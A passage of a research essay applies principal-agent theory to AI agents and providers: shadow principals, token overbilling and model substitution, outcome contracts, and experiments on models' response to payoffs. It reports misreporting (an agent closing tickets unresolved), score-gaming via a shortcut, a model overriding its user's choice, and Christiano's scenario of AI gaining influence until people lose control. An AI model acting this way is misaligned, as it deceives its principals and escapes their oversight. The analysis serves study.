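They also consider the objection that language models may not be rational. They reply that developers train and deploy these models to optimise objective functions, so maximising behaviour is often a better assumption for models than for people. This inference is too quick, because even if training optimises for a high score, the resulting model may simply have habits that scored well.

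Mechanism design, a branch of economics, offers two kinds of rule. A principal can restrict what an AI agent is able to do, for example by denying it access to the payments system, which works whatever the agent prefers. Or the principal can attach rewards and penalties to outcomes. Rauba and colleagues call for research on incentives of the second kind, such as reputation and tournaments, but they do not say what a model would receive or why the model would value it. Kolt does not show that incentives must fail. The two positions could be reconciled if some models, in some settings, respond to rewards and others do not.

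### Who is the principal?

The firm may not be the only party for whom an AI agent works. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue that an agent may appear to serve its user while giving weight to the interests of "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser. Users may believe that they alone control the agent and so see no reason to take precautions.

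The worked example shows how little it takes for a shadow principal to matter. Suppose that the provider is the agent and cannot pay fines, and that an advertiser secretly pays it 5 for taking the careless option, say by recommending the advertiser's product instead of comparing all of them. The incentive constraint becomes

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b + 5

The bonus has to rise from 33.3 to 50, which leaves the principal 40 on average. The principal would do better to pay nothing and accept careless work, which leaves 50 on average. Any side payment above 1.25 makes care cost the principal more than it is worth. A principal who does not know about the advertiser will keep offering 33.3 for careful work and get careless work.

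Stocker and Lehr expect this pressure to grow. Advertisers pay for much of the web because people look at it, and if AI agents do the browsing, that money may go to influencing the agents instead. Customers with the skill and data to adapt their own AI systems can protect themselves better than those who use a commercial product unmodified. Disclosure would help, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. Stocker and Lehr therefore call for measurement systems that can detect whose interests an AI agent serves. Their essay does not estimate how common the problem is, though comparisons like those proposed in *Et Tu, Brute?* could begin to do so.

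Kolt thinks that AI agents should not serve their users single-mindedly, because a user's interests can conflict with those of other people. He leaves open how to weigh these interests and how far a company may build its own interests into the product. A user needs answers to both questions before judging whether an AI agent has shirked, since what looks like shirking may be what another principal ordered.

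### Do abler agents take more?

If AI systems come to pursue their own aims, agency theory might indicate how much they could gain at people's expense. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the theory to criticise a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, some come to seek influence, and people eventually lose control.

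Hanson reads this as a prediction that agency rents and failures will grow until people are far worse off than before. He finds it more plausible that they grow in proportion to the work. If AI doubles the value produced, the losses roughly double too, and the principal still gains. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet they typically find only modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones.

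The worked example partly supports him. The rent does not depend on how clever the agent is, and the principal is always left with at least 50, because it can accept careless work and pay nothing. But this limit exists only because the principal knows everything the agent might do.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether he expected AI systems to earn enormous rents. He said he did not, but that people might grow richer in absolute terms while AI systems used ordinary rents to gain a larger share of influence over the future, with any conflict coming later. Agency theory covers how much an agent can earn, but not what the agent does with its earnings.

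They also discuss the worry that an AI system will reach its goal in a harmful way that nobody foresaw. Most agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that one can easily write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. He suggested that economists have paid this problem little attention, perhaps because the conclusion is so immediate.

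Suppose the agent in the worked example also has a method that costs it nothing, succeeds 90% of the time and does 1,000 worth of damage that the principal has not thought of. With a bonus of 33.3, the agent earns 30 on average by this method and only 16.7 by careful work, so it chooses the harmful method. The principal's average payoff is then 90 − 30 − 1,000 = −940. The agent's rent is still only 30, so a small rent does not guarantee that the principal's loss will be small.

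Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal is less capable of reasoning than the agent, and found two papers. A reader objected that they had not described how they searched. They also had to withdraw a statement that agents always extract some rent, after another reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a model without any. (The risk-averse agent with savings of 20 earns none either.)

Most agency models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to a contract. A commenter replied that people might well keep using them as long as the losses stayed small.

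Hanson answered that he had never claimed to have strong evidence against Christiano. His claim was that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He dismissed complaints about brittle models as objections that could be raised against any theory. This is a fair reply to a general complaint about models, but it does not address the specific complaint that these models leave out unforeseen actions, and Hanson offers no model that includes them.

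Carlier and Davidson do not estimate how large the rents of AI systems would be. Difficulty in monitoring would raise them, while the ease of copying an AI system could increase competition and lower them. They suggest that computing could replace wages in the models, since AI needs it to run. But needing computing does not imply a preference for more of it, just as a car needs petrol but does not prefer a full tank. Carlier and Davidson acknowledge that it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to hold a rent, particularly if someone switches it off when the task is done.

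## What can a provider hide from a customer who pays by the token?

A customer who pays by the token gets an answer and a bill showing a model name, a token count, and a price per token. The customer usually cannot check which model produced the answer, how much computing it took, or whether the token count is right.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $6 per million to run, and it also has access to a cheaper model that costs $1. If it is honest, it makes $4 per million tokens. If it secretly sends a fifth of the requests to the cheaper model, it makes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = $5, which is 25% more. If it keeps the advertised model but gets it to write twice as much, it makes $8 on work that should have earned $4.

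With price p, cost per token c and x tokens, the provider's profit is

(p − c) · x

The quality of the answer does not appear in this formula, so in the short run the provider gains from using a cheaper model and giving a longer answer. A fixed fee F per task would change the profit to F − c·x. The provider would then gain from a shorter answer, but still from a cheaper model. Both schemes reward quality only through the customer's threat to leave.

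### Did the advertised model answer?

Customers don't get what they paid for when a provider substitutes a smaller model or a quantized version of the advertised one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less memory and computing. Providers can do this to save money, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that substitution can also have a more innocent cause, such as rerouting requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

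Much of the measured evidence concerns resellers rather than model developers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025, comparing their answers to chosen questions with those of known models.

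In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. When Zhang and colleagues tested this fingerprinting method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average. But the method does not always identify the substitute correctly. At two resellers, GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official service. Replacing GPT-5 with such a small model should have lowered its accuracy more than that.

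The same study also found a large loss of quality when the model appeared to be the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the three resellers, although its fingerprint was correct at all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off the model's written reasoning or cut it short to save money. If so, a test of the model's identity could not have detected the change.

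Across the 24 cases, a reseller's price relative to the official price did not predict how much accuracy the customer lost, although the sample is small. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so most of these sellers had little to lose if a customer caught them. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence about large providers that trade under their own names. The tests also cannot show whether any substitution was deliberate.

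Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found silent substitutions among more established middlemen too. Their paper, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through a single account. The researchers also held 25-turn conversations in which they told the model a preference, changed it halfway through, and asked about it at the end. Memory was worse on some gateways, which can happen when a gateway drops earlier parts of a conversation to save tokens.

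### Why substitution is hard to detect

Different models have recognisable writing styles, but a quantized model writes almost exactly like the original. Cai and colleagues report that a text classifier can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same family with about 80%. Classifiers trained to tell original models from quantized copies had an accuracy near 50%, no better than guessing. The copies could still be worse, because two models can write in the same style but differ in how often they are right.

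Asking the model what it is does not work well either, since a provider can secretly instruct it to give another name. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or it can use a substitute for a small share of requests. If it substitutes on a random 5% of requests, an auditor who sends 20 questions has a 36% chance of never reaching the substitute.

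Honest providers make substitution harder to detect by changing settings that affect a model's answers, such as how much randomness it uses, without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test based on the fact that such settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas substituting another model on some queries produces a few answers that look very unlikely for the advertised model. The paper reports that the test detects low rates of substitution with few queries and limits false alarms across a range of honest providers.

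To get better evidence, the customer needs the provider's help. Some providers disclose the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which are harder to fake than text. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can prove which model ran. Using such hardware would be what Jensen and Meckling call a bonding cost, which an honest provider might accept to distinguish itself from the others.

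### Is the number of tokens right?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation in which OpenAI and Google say they charge for these reasoning tokens. OpenAI's documentation adds that customers cannot see the tokens through its API. Customers typically get a summary instead. According to *CoIn* (2025), the hidden tokens often far outnumber those in the answer, so a customer may be unable to count most of the tokens it pays for.

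A provider can overcharge even for text the customer sees, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. It could report a long word as three tokens when the model produced it as one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem and proves that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport the split. A provider could switch to such a price and keep its average profit margin. But charging by the character would not stop it from using a cheaper model or writing longer answers.

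The price can be wrong even when the count is right. Providers often charge less for cached tokens, which are parts of the input that they have processed before and stored. Lin and colleagues compared each gateway's charges with

(input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

Suppose a customer sends 10,000 input tokens, of which 8,000 are cached, at prices of $2 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. The input should cost $0.0056. A gateway that ignores the cache discount charges $0.02, more than three times as much. Lin and colleagues found departures from announced prices among the ten gateways. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites billing deviations of up to 62.8% from an audit of commercial gateways.

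A trusted third-party auditor with access to the provider's model can catch false token counts fairly easily. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor estimates how many tokens the model should use for a given text and compares this with the provider's reports. About 70 queries are enough to flag a provider that misreports. For hidden reasoning, *CoIn* proposes that providers commit to their tokens in a form an auditor can verify. The auditor would also check that the reasoning is relevant to the answer, since otherwise a provider could add filler.

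None of this helps if the provider reports the tokens correctly but gets the model to produce more than the answer needs. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible would raise the bill without any false tokens, even if the customer could read all the reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested several ways a provider could lengthen answers. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average.

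To detect this, Chen and colleagues ask each question twice, once as usual and once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. The request normally makes the answer much longer, but it adds far less if the provider has already lengthened the answer. On four open models, the method had an average detection rate of 85.1% and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of unmanipulated services.

They then tried it on 15 live services and flagged seven. At a false alarm rate of 2%, 15 honest services would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers measured that rate on models whose hidden instructions they had set themselves. A live service may tell its model to be thorough because customers like thorough answers. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed lengthening as manipulation, whatever its purpose, so their result shows that customers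 often don't control the length of answers, but it doesn't show that seven companies set out to overcharge.

### Paying the provider a share of the result

A customer who can measure quality could pay for it directly, as in the linear contract for human agents. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson work out what share of the result the customer should offer when the provider secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens.

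They assume that each further token helps less than the one before. With x tokens, a model's accuracy in percent is

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k determines how quickly it gets there. The provider receives a share α of the result and pays c for each token, so it earns α·q(x) − c·x. The customer keeps (1 − α)·q(x). All of these amounts are in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the customer.

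The first token adds αMk to the provider's pay and costs c. The provider therefore does nothing unless the share exceeds the activation threshold

τ = c / (Mk)

Above this threshold, it keeps adding tokens until the next one would cost as much as it earns, which happens when αMk·e^(−kx) = c. Solving for x gives the provider's best token budget:

x = (1/k) · ln(α/τ)

Accuracy is then M(1 − τ/α), and the provider's profit is

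M · (α − τ − τ·ln(α/τ))

The provider works out this profit for each model and uses the more profitable one.

If there were only one model, the customer would choose α to maximise (1 − α)·M·(1 − τ/α). A larger share α raises accuracy but leaves the customer a smaller fraction of its value. Setting the derivative to zero gives τ/α² = 1, so the best share is √τ, and the customer gets M(1 − √τ)².

Now the provider can choose between a cheap model with M = 60 and τ = 0.04 and a better model with M = 90 and τ = 0.09. If the customer could choose the model, it would pick the better one, offer a share of √0.09 = 0.30, and get 44.1. But at that share the provider earns 10.8 with the cheap model and only 9.1 with the better one, so it uses the cheap model and the customer gets 36.4.

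The provider changes models at a share of about 0.416, where both are equally profitable:

| Share offered | Model the provider uses | Accuracy (%) | Customer gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Cheap | 48.0 | 38.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | Cheap | 52.0 | 36.4 | 10.8 |
| Just under 0.416 | Cheap | 54.2 | 31.7 | 16.9 |
| 0.416 | Better | 70.5 | 41.2 | 16.9 |
| 0.50 | Better | 73.8 | 36.9 | 23.0 |

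If the customer accepts the cheap model, its best offer is √0.04 = 0.20, which gives it a payoff of 38.4. Offering 0.416 raises that to 41.2. A customer that started at 0.20 and raised its offer gradually might never discover this, because its payoff would fall until the provider switched models.

The token count is a poor guide to what the provider has done. If k is 0.002 for both models, the token count falls by a third at the switch, from about 1,170 to 765, while accuracy rises by 16 points and the provider's costs more than double, from 5.6 to 12.4.

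When the provider's share is 0.416, the two parties together get 58.1. They would get 62.4 if the provider kept the whole result, because it would then have every reason to use the better model well. The customer could in principle collect all of that by selling the job to the provider for 62.4 in advance. If the provider won't pay in advance, adding a flat fee to its share only costs the customer money. Whatever the customer spends on measuring accuracy also reduces its gain.

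### How well does the model fit?

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their accuracy curve to six small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They used 2,962 questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 12,032 from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The curves fit closely once the researchers allowed for the tokens a model generates before it gets anything right. On MATH, this was about 1,000 tokens for the DeepSeek models, which reason at length, and under 200 for the Llama models. These tokens are a fixed cost to the provider, so they can raise the share the customer has to offer.

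They then paired the models, six pairs on MATH and eight on MMLU-Pro, and had a simple learning program act as the provider. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program received a randomly chosen share, picked a model and one of 21 token budgets, and then saw its earnings from 16 questions. The share at which it learned to switch models was typically within 10–15% of the prediction. For the two smallest Llama models on MATH, it switched at 0.409, compared with a predicted 0.367. In the four pairs where the theory predicted no switch, the program always used the model the theory predicted.

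A second program acted as the customer on the MATH benchmark, choosing among 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against a provider that had finished learning. The share it settled on was close to the theoretical best.

This is a good check of the mathematics but weaker evidence about real providers. Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves, in most cases so that a switch would occur. They also gave the provider's program the form of the profit formula to speed up its learning, though a version without it showed similar trends after more rounds. When they asked three larger language models to act as the provider and maximise profit, all three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than the most profitable amount.

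### Paying by score when costs are unknown

The customer can calculate the share of 0.416 only if it knows what each model costs to run. Sreenivas and Larson defend this requirement by assuming the seller uses publicly available models, which fits a small software company better than a developer that runs its own model. If the customer underestimates the better model's cost and offers 0.40 instead of 0.416, the provider uses the cheap model and the customer's payoff falls from 41.2 to 32.4.

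*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) avoids this problem. In its setup, the provider chooses among several models, and an automatic evaluator scores each answer. The customer knows from past data how often each model earns each score. The customer does not know the models' costs, only an upper limit b on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. Payments cannot be negative.

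Suppose the customer pays a bonus B whenever an answer passes some test. Let P be the probability that the best model passes, and Q the highest probability for any cheaper model. Using the best model then raises the provider's expected pay by at least B·(P − Q) and its costs by at most b. The provider will therefore choose the best model if

B = b / (P − Q)

whatever the exact costs are. The customer's expected payment is B·P, or

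b / (1 − Q/P)

The customer should therefore choose the test with the lowest ratio of Q to P, which is the ratio of false positives to true positives. Saig and colleagues prove that, among contracts that work for all costs within the limit, none has a lower expected payment. If the customer wants to keep the largest single payment low instead, it should choose the test with the largest difference between P and Q.

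When there is only one cheaper option and the customer knows the exact cost difference, the formula for B is the same as the bonus formula in the worked example.

Setting the limit too high makes the contract proportionally more expensive but does not make the provider switch. In the worked example, though, where care costs 10, a limit of 12 is enough to make careless work at no pay the better choice for the customer.

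Saig and colleagues calculated these contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, using published test results and estimates of electricity costs. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15%. The contract for the easier set cost more because the three models' pass rates were closer together there, which made a pass weaker evidence that the provider had used the best model.

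They also looked at conversation, where GPT-4 had scored answers from 1 to 10. The lowest expected payment rose from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, again 15%. This contract pays only for answers with top scores, so it might put off a provider that dislikes risk. The contract with the smallest maximum payment is easier to accept because it pays nothing for the lowest score, a basic rate for the middle scores and extra for the highest. The paper reports that uncertainty about costs raises this maximum by 1.7%, but the amounts it lists, $6.16 and $6.63, are 7.6% apart.

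For a customer who has already decided on the best model and has good data on scores, the contract of Saig and colleagues is safer. The customer can't learn from that contract alone whether the best model is worth the money, but can repeat the calculation for each model and compare. Saig and colleagues also take the quality of each model's answers as given, although a provider could use the right model and cut its reasoning short, as Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers did. The contract can cover this only if the customer treats each combination of model and token budget as a separate option and knows how well each one scores. Sreenivas and Larson include the choice of how many tokens to use in their analysis from the start.

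Both contracts depend on a measure of quality that the provider cannot manipulate. Neither paper tests its contract on a company that sells AI services.

### Who decides that a case is resolved?

Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma argued in 2026 that prices for AI agents should depend more on outcomes, because token prices reward hidden effort too little. One simple way is to charge for each completed task, such as each customer-service case the agent resolves. The provider then pays for its own tokens and gains nothing by using more than the case needs. It can still save money by using a cheaper model, but it loses the fee whenever that model fails.

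This works only if the seller's count of resolved cases is roughly accurate. Suppose a shop buys such a service and, as in the worked example, care costs the seller 10 and raises the chance of resolving a case from 0.5 to 0.8. The seller counts a case as resolved if the shopper doesn't write back, but half of the shoppers whose problem is unsolved give up without complaining. The seller then earns the fee 90% of the time with careful work and 75% of the time with careless work. To make care worthwhile, the fee has to rise from 33.3 to 10/0.15 = 66.7. On average, the shop then pays 60 for a result worth 80 and keeps only 20.

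The shop would have kept 50 by accepting careless work and paying nothing for it. In this example, paying per resolved case stops being worthwhile for the shop once more than one in eleven dissatisfied shoppers gives up silently. The AI agent mentioned earlier, which closed tickets without resolving them, would affect the count in the same way.

Letting the shop decide would create the opposite problem, because the shop saves the fee whenever it calls a resolved case unresolved. Shoppers have no stake in the fee, but many will not answer a survey. The contract could delay payment for some weeks and cancel it if the shopper returns with the same problem. This would catch some false resolutions, but not those where the shopper has gone elsewhere. An outside auditor could also check a sample of closed cases, at a cost.

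A single fee for all cases also encourages the seller to put its effort into the easier ones. If care raises the chance of resolving a difficult case only from 0.1 to 0.2, then at a fee of 33.3 it adds 3.3 to the seller's expected pay, which is less than its cost of 10. The seller will neglect such cases or pass them to the shop's own staff, and its success rate on the cases it keeps will look good. A higher fee for difficult cases would help, but someone would have to decide which cases are difficult.

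In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect substantial demand for information about how well AI agents perform, including benchmarks and word of mouth. They suggest that people will use AI agents to test other agents, and they expect buyers to worry that sellers will tune their products to the benchmarks.

Charging by the case may also shift the token problem to the software company that sells resolved cases. That company may still buy its model from a provider by the token, in which case it cannot see which model answered or why the reasoning was so long. It can probably find out more easily than the shop can, because it sends many similar requests and can compare providers on the same cases.

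## Do language models respond to promised pay and penalties?

Although a model receives none of the money its provider earns, a promise of pay might still change what it does, since its instructions change so much else. Researchers who test this use the word incentive for three different things:

- Stated payoffs are rules of a game. The experimenter tells the model how many points each action earns and lets it choose.
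- Promises and threats are sentences added to an ordinary task, such as the offer of a bonus for a correct answer. Nobody pays the bonus.
- Granted resources are real. The system gives the AI agent a larger model, more tokens or wider permissions, or withholds them.

In the worked example, the agent takes care if 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b. An agent that is told the payoffs has every number in this condition, while an agent that is promised a bonus has only a claim about the bonus b. Giving the agent extra resources changes the chances of success but not b.

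### Moral hazard in teams

The most detailed experiment with stated payoffs builds on a theory of teams that Holmström published in 1982. Each member i chooses an effort e_i at a private cost c_i(e_i), and together the members produce a result Y, which they share. More effort by one member is worthwhile for the team as long as it adds more than it costs:

∂Y/∂e_i > c_i′(e_i)

But a member who receives only a share α_i of the result gains α_i · ∂Y/∂e_i from extra effort, and so stops working too early.

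Suppose four people each do one part of a job. As before, care costs each of them 10 and adds 30 to the expected value of the job. With equal shares, a careful member gets back only 7.5 of the 30, so nobody takes care and the team loses 4 × 20 = 80. Unequal shares can't get all four to take care, because each needs at least a third of the extra value. When effort varies continuously, each member would need all of the extra value to choose the best level, so even a team of two has this problem. Holmström showed that if effort is hidden and the members share out the whole result, in general no way of dividing it produces the best effort.

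An outsider can help by keeping the team's output when it falls short. Suppose luck plays no part and each of the four members adds 30 if careful and nothing if careless. If they share 120 equally when all four are careful and get nothing otherwise, a member who shirks saves 10 but loses 30 in pay. This works only if each member expects the others to be careful, because if anyone else shirks, the pay is zero anyway.

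### A game in which helping is costly

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) turned this problem into a text game for AI agents. In the basic version, two players each have a case with four options. Every option has a visible value, but one is unsafe, and only the other player can find out which. In one example, the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the 8.

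Each player can answer an easy question about its own case and earn 0.35. Or it can give up the 0.35 and pay a cost k, normally 0.10, to uncover the unsafe option in the other player's case and post an anonymous warning. Both players then choose an option. A correct choice earns a player 0.15, and each gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

If players use every warning, and a player without one picks the unsafe option, the payoffs to a player are:

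| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Player does not help | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A player gains by helping only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will help too. If k is above 0.15, it does not gain even then. But until k reaches 0.30, both players would be better off if both helped than if neither did. Between 0.15 and 0.30, therefore, each player gains by leaving the work to the other, although both are worse off if both do so.

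Malenfant let the models play both parts at nine different costs. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 helped:

| Cost of helping (k) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 55.6 |
| 0.15 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.40 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 0 |

Sol and Opus both helped less often as the cost of helping rose, but Opus still helped at least half the time until the cost reached 0.30, and Sol until it reached 0.35. Both therefore often helped when a purely self-interested player would have left the helping to its partner. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also helped less often at higher costs, but it increasingly gave invalid answers, which counted as not helping.

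In a group of ten, a player's help earns the team reward only if all nine others also help, so helping is worthwhile only for a player who is about 99% sure of each of them. Opus helped in 90% of cases in pairs but only 14.7% in groups of ten. Sol still helped in 96% of cases in groups of ten. But if nine partners each help 96% of the time, all nine help only 69% of the time, which is not often enough to make helping worthwhile.

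### Where should a self-interested model switch?

In the full game, a player's best action depends on what it expects of its partner. Malenfant removed this complication by scripting the partner to cooperate. If the tested model helped, the team succeeded, and if it didn't, the team failed. The model's own final choice was correct either way. The team's reward was worth 1 in total, and Malenfant varied the share α that went to the tested model. Its payoffs were then

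- helping: 0.15 + α − k
- not helping: 0.15 + 0.35

so helping pays if α is above

α* = 0.35 + k

When helping costs 0.10, for example, the model needs 45% of the team's reward. Helping always benefited the team as a whole, because it cost the helper at most 0.75 and gained the team at least 1.

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share, with the payoffs displayed in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which they helped. The last column gives the average distance between α* and the share at which the model helped half the time.

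| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | Exact tie | Helping gains 0.05 | All cases where helping loses | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 | none |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | none |

Muse and Fable have no mean error because they helped more than half the time at every share tested.

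Sol and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the prediction even more closely than their errors suggest. The switching point is an interpolation between shares that were 0.05 apart near the boundary. Sol's error of 0.013 comes almost entirely from helping in most ties, where both actions paid the same. Nemotron rarely helped in ties, so its error has the opposite sign.

The small error for Opus is misleading. Opus helped in 14.8% of cases when it lost 0.05 by helping, but in about 59% of cases when it lost more. A player weighing its own loss against its partner's safety would help less often as the loss grew. The estimate of 0.030 describes a sharp change near the boundary but does not account for what Opus did further away.

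### Understanding a payoff and acting on it

Malenfant also tested whether the models could identify which action paid more. Four of the five got all 1,005 questions right, and Nemotron got 99.7%. Fable helped in 97.9% of losing cases even though it could identify the action that paid more.

The incentive constraint assumes that the agent wants the larger payoff. But in this experiment the payoff is only a number in a text, and a model's training determines whether the model acts on that number or on something else in the text.

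The models' short explanations fit this. When not helping paid 0.50 and helping paid 0.45, Sol typically compared the two figures and chose the larger. Fable made the same comparison and then wrote, in one case, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." But the prompt had asked the models to check safety or format as well as payoffs, which may have encouraged such remarks. The explanations also may not describe what actually produced the choices.

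These results do not show that Sol is selfish or Fable generous. The prompt gave the models a private objective, so a model that follows instructions and can subtract would switch at α* even if it did not value points. In the full game, at a cost of 0.15, Fable helped in only 5.6% of cases. This might be because help could be wasted in the full game, whereas refusing to help in the scripted game was certain to cause an unsafe choice, but the two games also differ in other ways.

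In earlier work that Malenfant recounts, Phelps and Ranson gave models an online shopping task with competing principals in 2023, and the models sometimes followed their training over the immediate user's preference. *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, by the blogger sphelps, describes a similar case in which a user wanted to watch a Nazi propaganda film and the AI agent chose a romantic comedy instead, citing OpenAI's ethical guidelines.

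### Rewarding the team's result

Tying a model's behaviour more closely to its score did not reliably make it help more either. Malenfant used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score in the game. This raised Muse's rate of team success from 22.2% to 100%, but its rate of helping fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The rewritten instructions relied on a shortcut that the team's perfect results in the original game did not reveal. In that game the unsafe option always had the highest value, so a player could take the second highest. When Malenfant made the lowest option unsafe instead, Muse never succeeded with the rewritten instructions but succeeded every time with its original ones.

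Malenfant then gave credit for helping only when it improved the result. Each situation came in several versions with different options unsafe, so no fixed rule could always work. With instructions chosen this way, Muse always helped and the team always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. But when the lowest option was unsafe, players seldom needed a warning, and helping improved the result in only 7.3% of cases. Muse, which had earlier helped too little, now helped more often than was useful.

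### Promises and threats in a prompt

Most requests to a model state no payoffs, but a user can promise it money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared models' accuracy with and without such a promise, including in prompts that gave the model a human persona. With the promise, the same model often did better on one task and worse on another, and the overall difference was small and not statistically significant.

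*Artificial Effort* explains this by arguing that language models have no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation and a model in effect always works as hard as it can. This argument is overstated, because a model computes more when it writes more tokens, and the prompt can affect how many it writes, as providers that secretly lengthen answers have shown.

Models also do better work when a prompt asks for it. In one experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models competed on four kinds of writing task. The prize was always funding for a healthcare project at a children's hospital. Some prompts added a passage stressing that the competition was important and that the model had to perform well. Output written with this passage was better in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It won 76.8% of paired comparisons overall, ranging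 from 84.0% for essays to 61.8% for translations.

The prize did not change, so the improvement came from the request itself. This is compatible with the finding that promised money did not raise accuracy, because the two experiments measured different things. A model can polish an essay when asked, but a request does not necessarily help it answer a hard question correctly.

The evidence on threats is mixed. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that threats were associated with changes in the performance of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, including improvements, but acknowledges that its design cannot establish what caused them. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), which tested how well models judge their own knowledge and reasoning, found that performance collapsed under hostile prompts that included an instruction forcing the model to comply. When that instruction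 was removed and the threat was kept, performance recovered, which would not be expected if the model feared the penalty.

These results leave open whether a model could work for pay. Nobody paid these models, and the theory does not predict that an agent will work for a bonus it has no reason to expect. The models may also have been doing their best already. If a threat did change a model's output, that would not prove that the model wanted to avoid the penalty, because almost any added text can change the output. More convincing evidence would be a model that took more care as the promised sum grew, but took no extra care when it would receive the sum whatever the result.

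### Is a larger budget an incentive?

Payment in computing is easier to make real than payment in money, because a system can actually hand over more tokens or a better model. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes contracts of this kind for personal AI agents that keep their memory and accounts for months. Su sets three requirements for an incentive:

- the principal can set it, and the AI agent can observe it before acting;
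- it depends on results that somebody has verified, not on what the AI agent claims;
- it changes what the AI agent can do or what it receives.

If a sentence promising a bonus changes neither the available actions nor their payoffs, an agent that chooses the best action will choose the same one as before. Any change in behaviour must then come from what the agent believes or from the model's sensitivity to wording.

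Su tested this with 60 tasks whose answers a program could check, 15 each of scheduling meetings, summarising tables, answering questions from documents, and planning steps that depend on one another. Su ran every task under four conditions, which paired two wordings with two set-ups, for a total of 240 runs. The wording was either neutral or told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. In the basic set-up, a small model had 1,200 tokens for reasoning and one attempt. In the other set-up, a larger model with 3,000 tokens handled all tasks except the tables, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt after a failure.

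With the basic set-up, the small model completed 54 of the 60 tasks under neutral wording and 52 under the wording about bonuses and employment, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). This result is weak evidence that wording never matters, because the model failed only six tasks under neutral wording and so had little room to improve. With the extra resources, it completed every task under both wordings, so the wording about bonuses and employment could not have helped.

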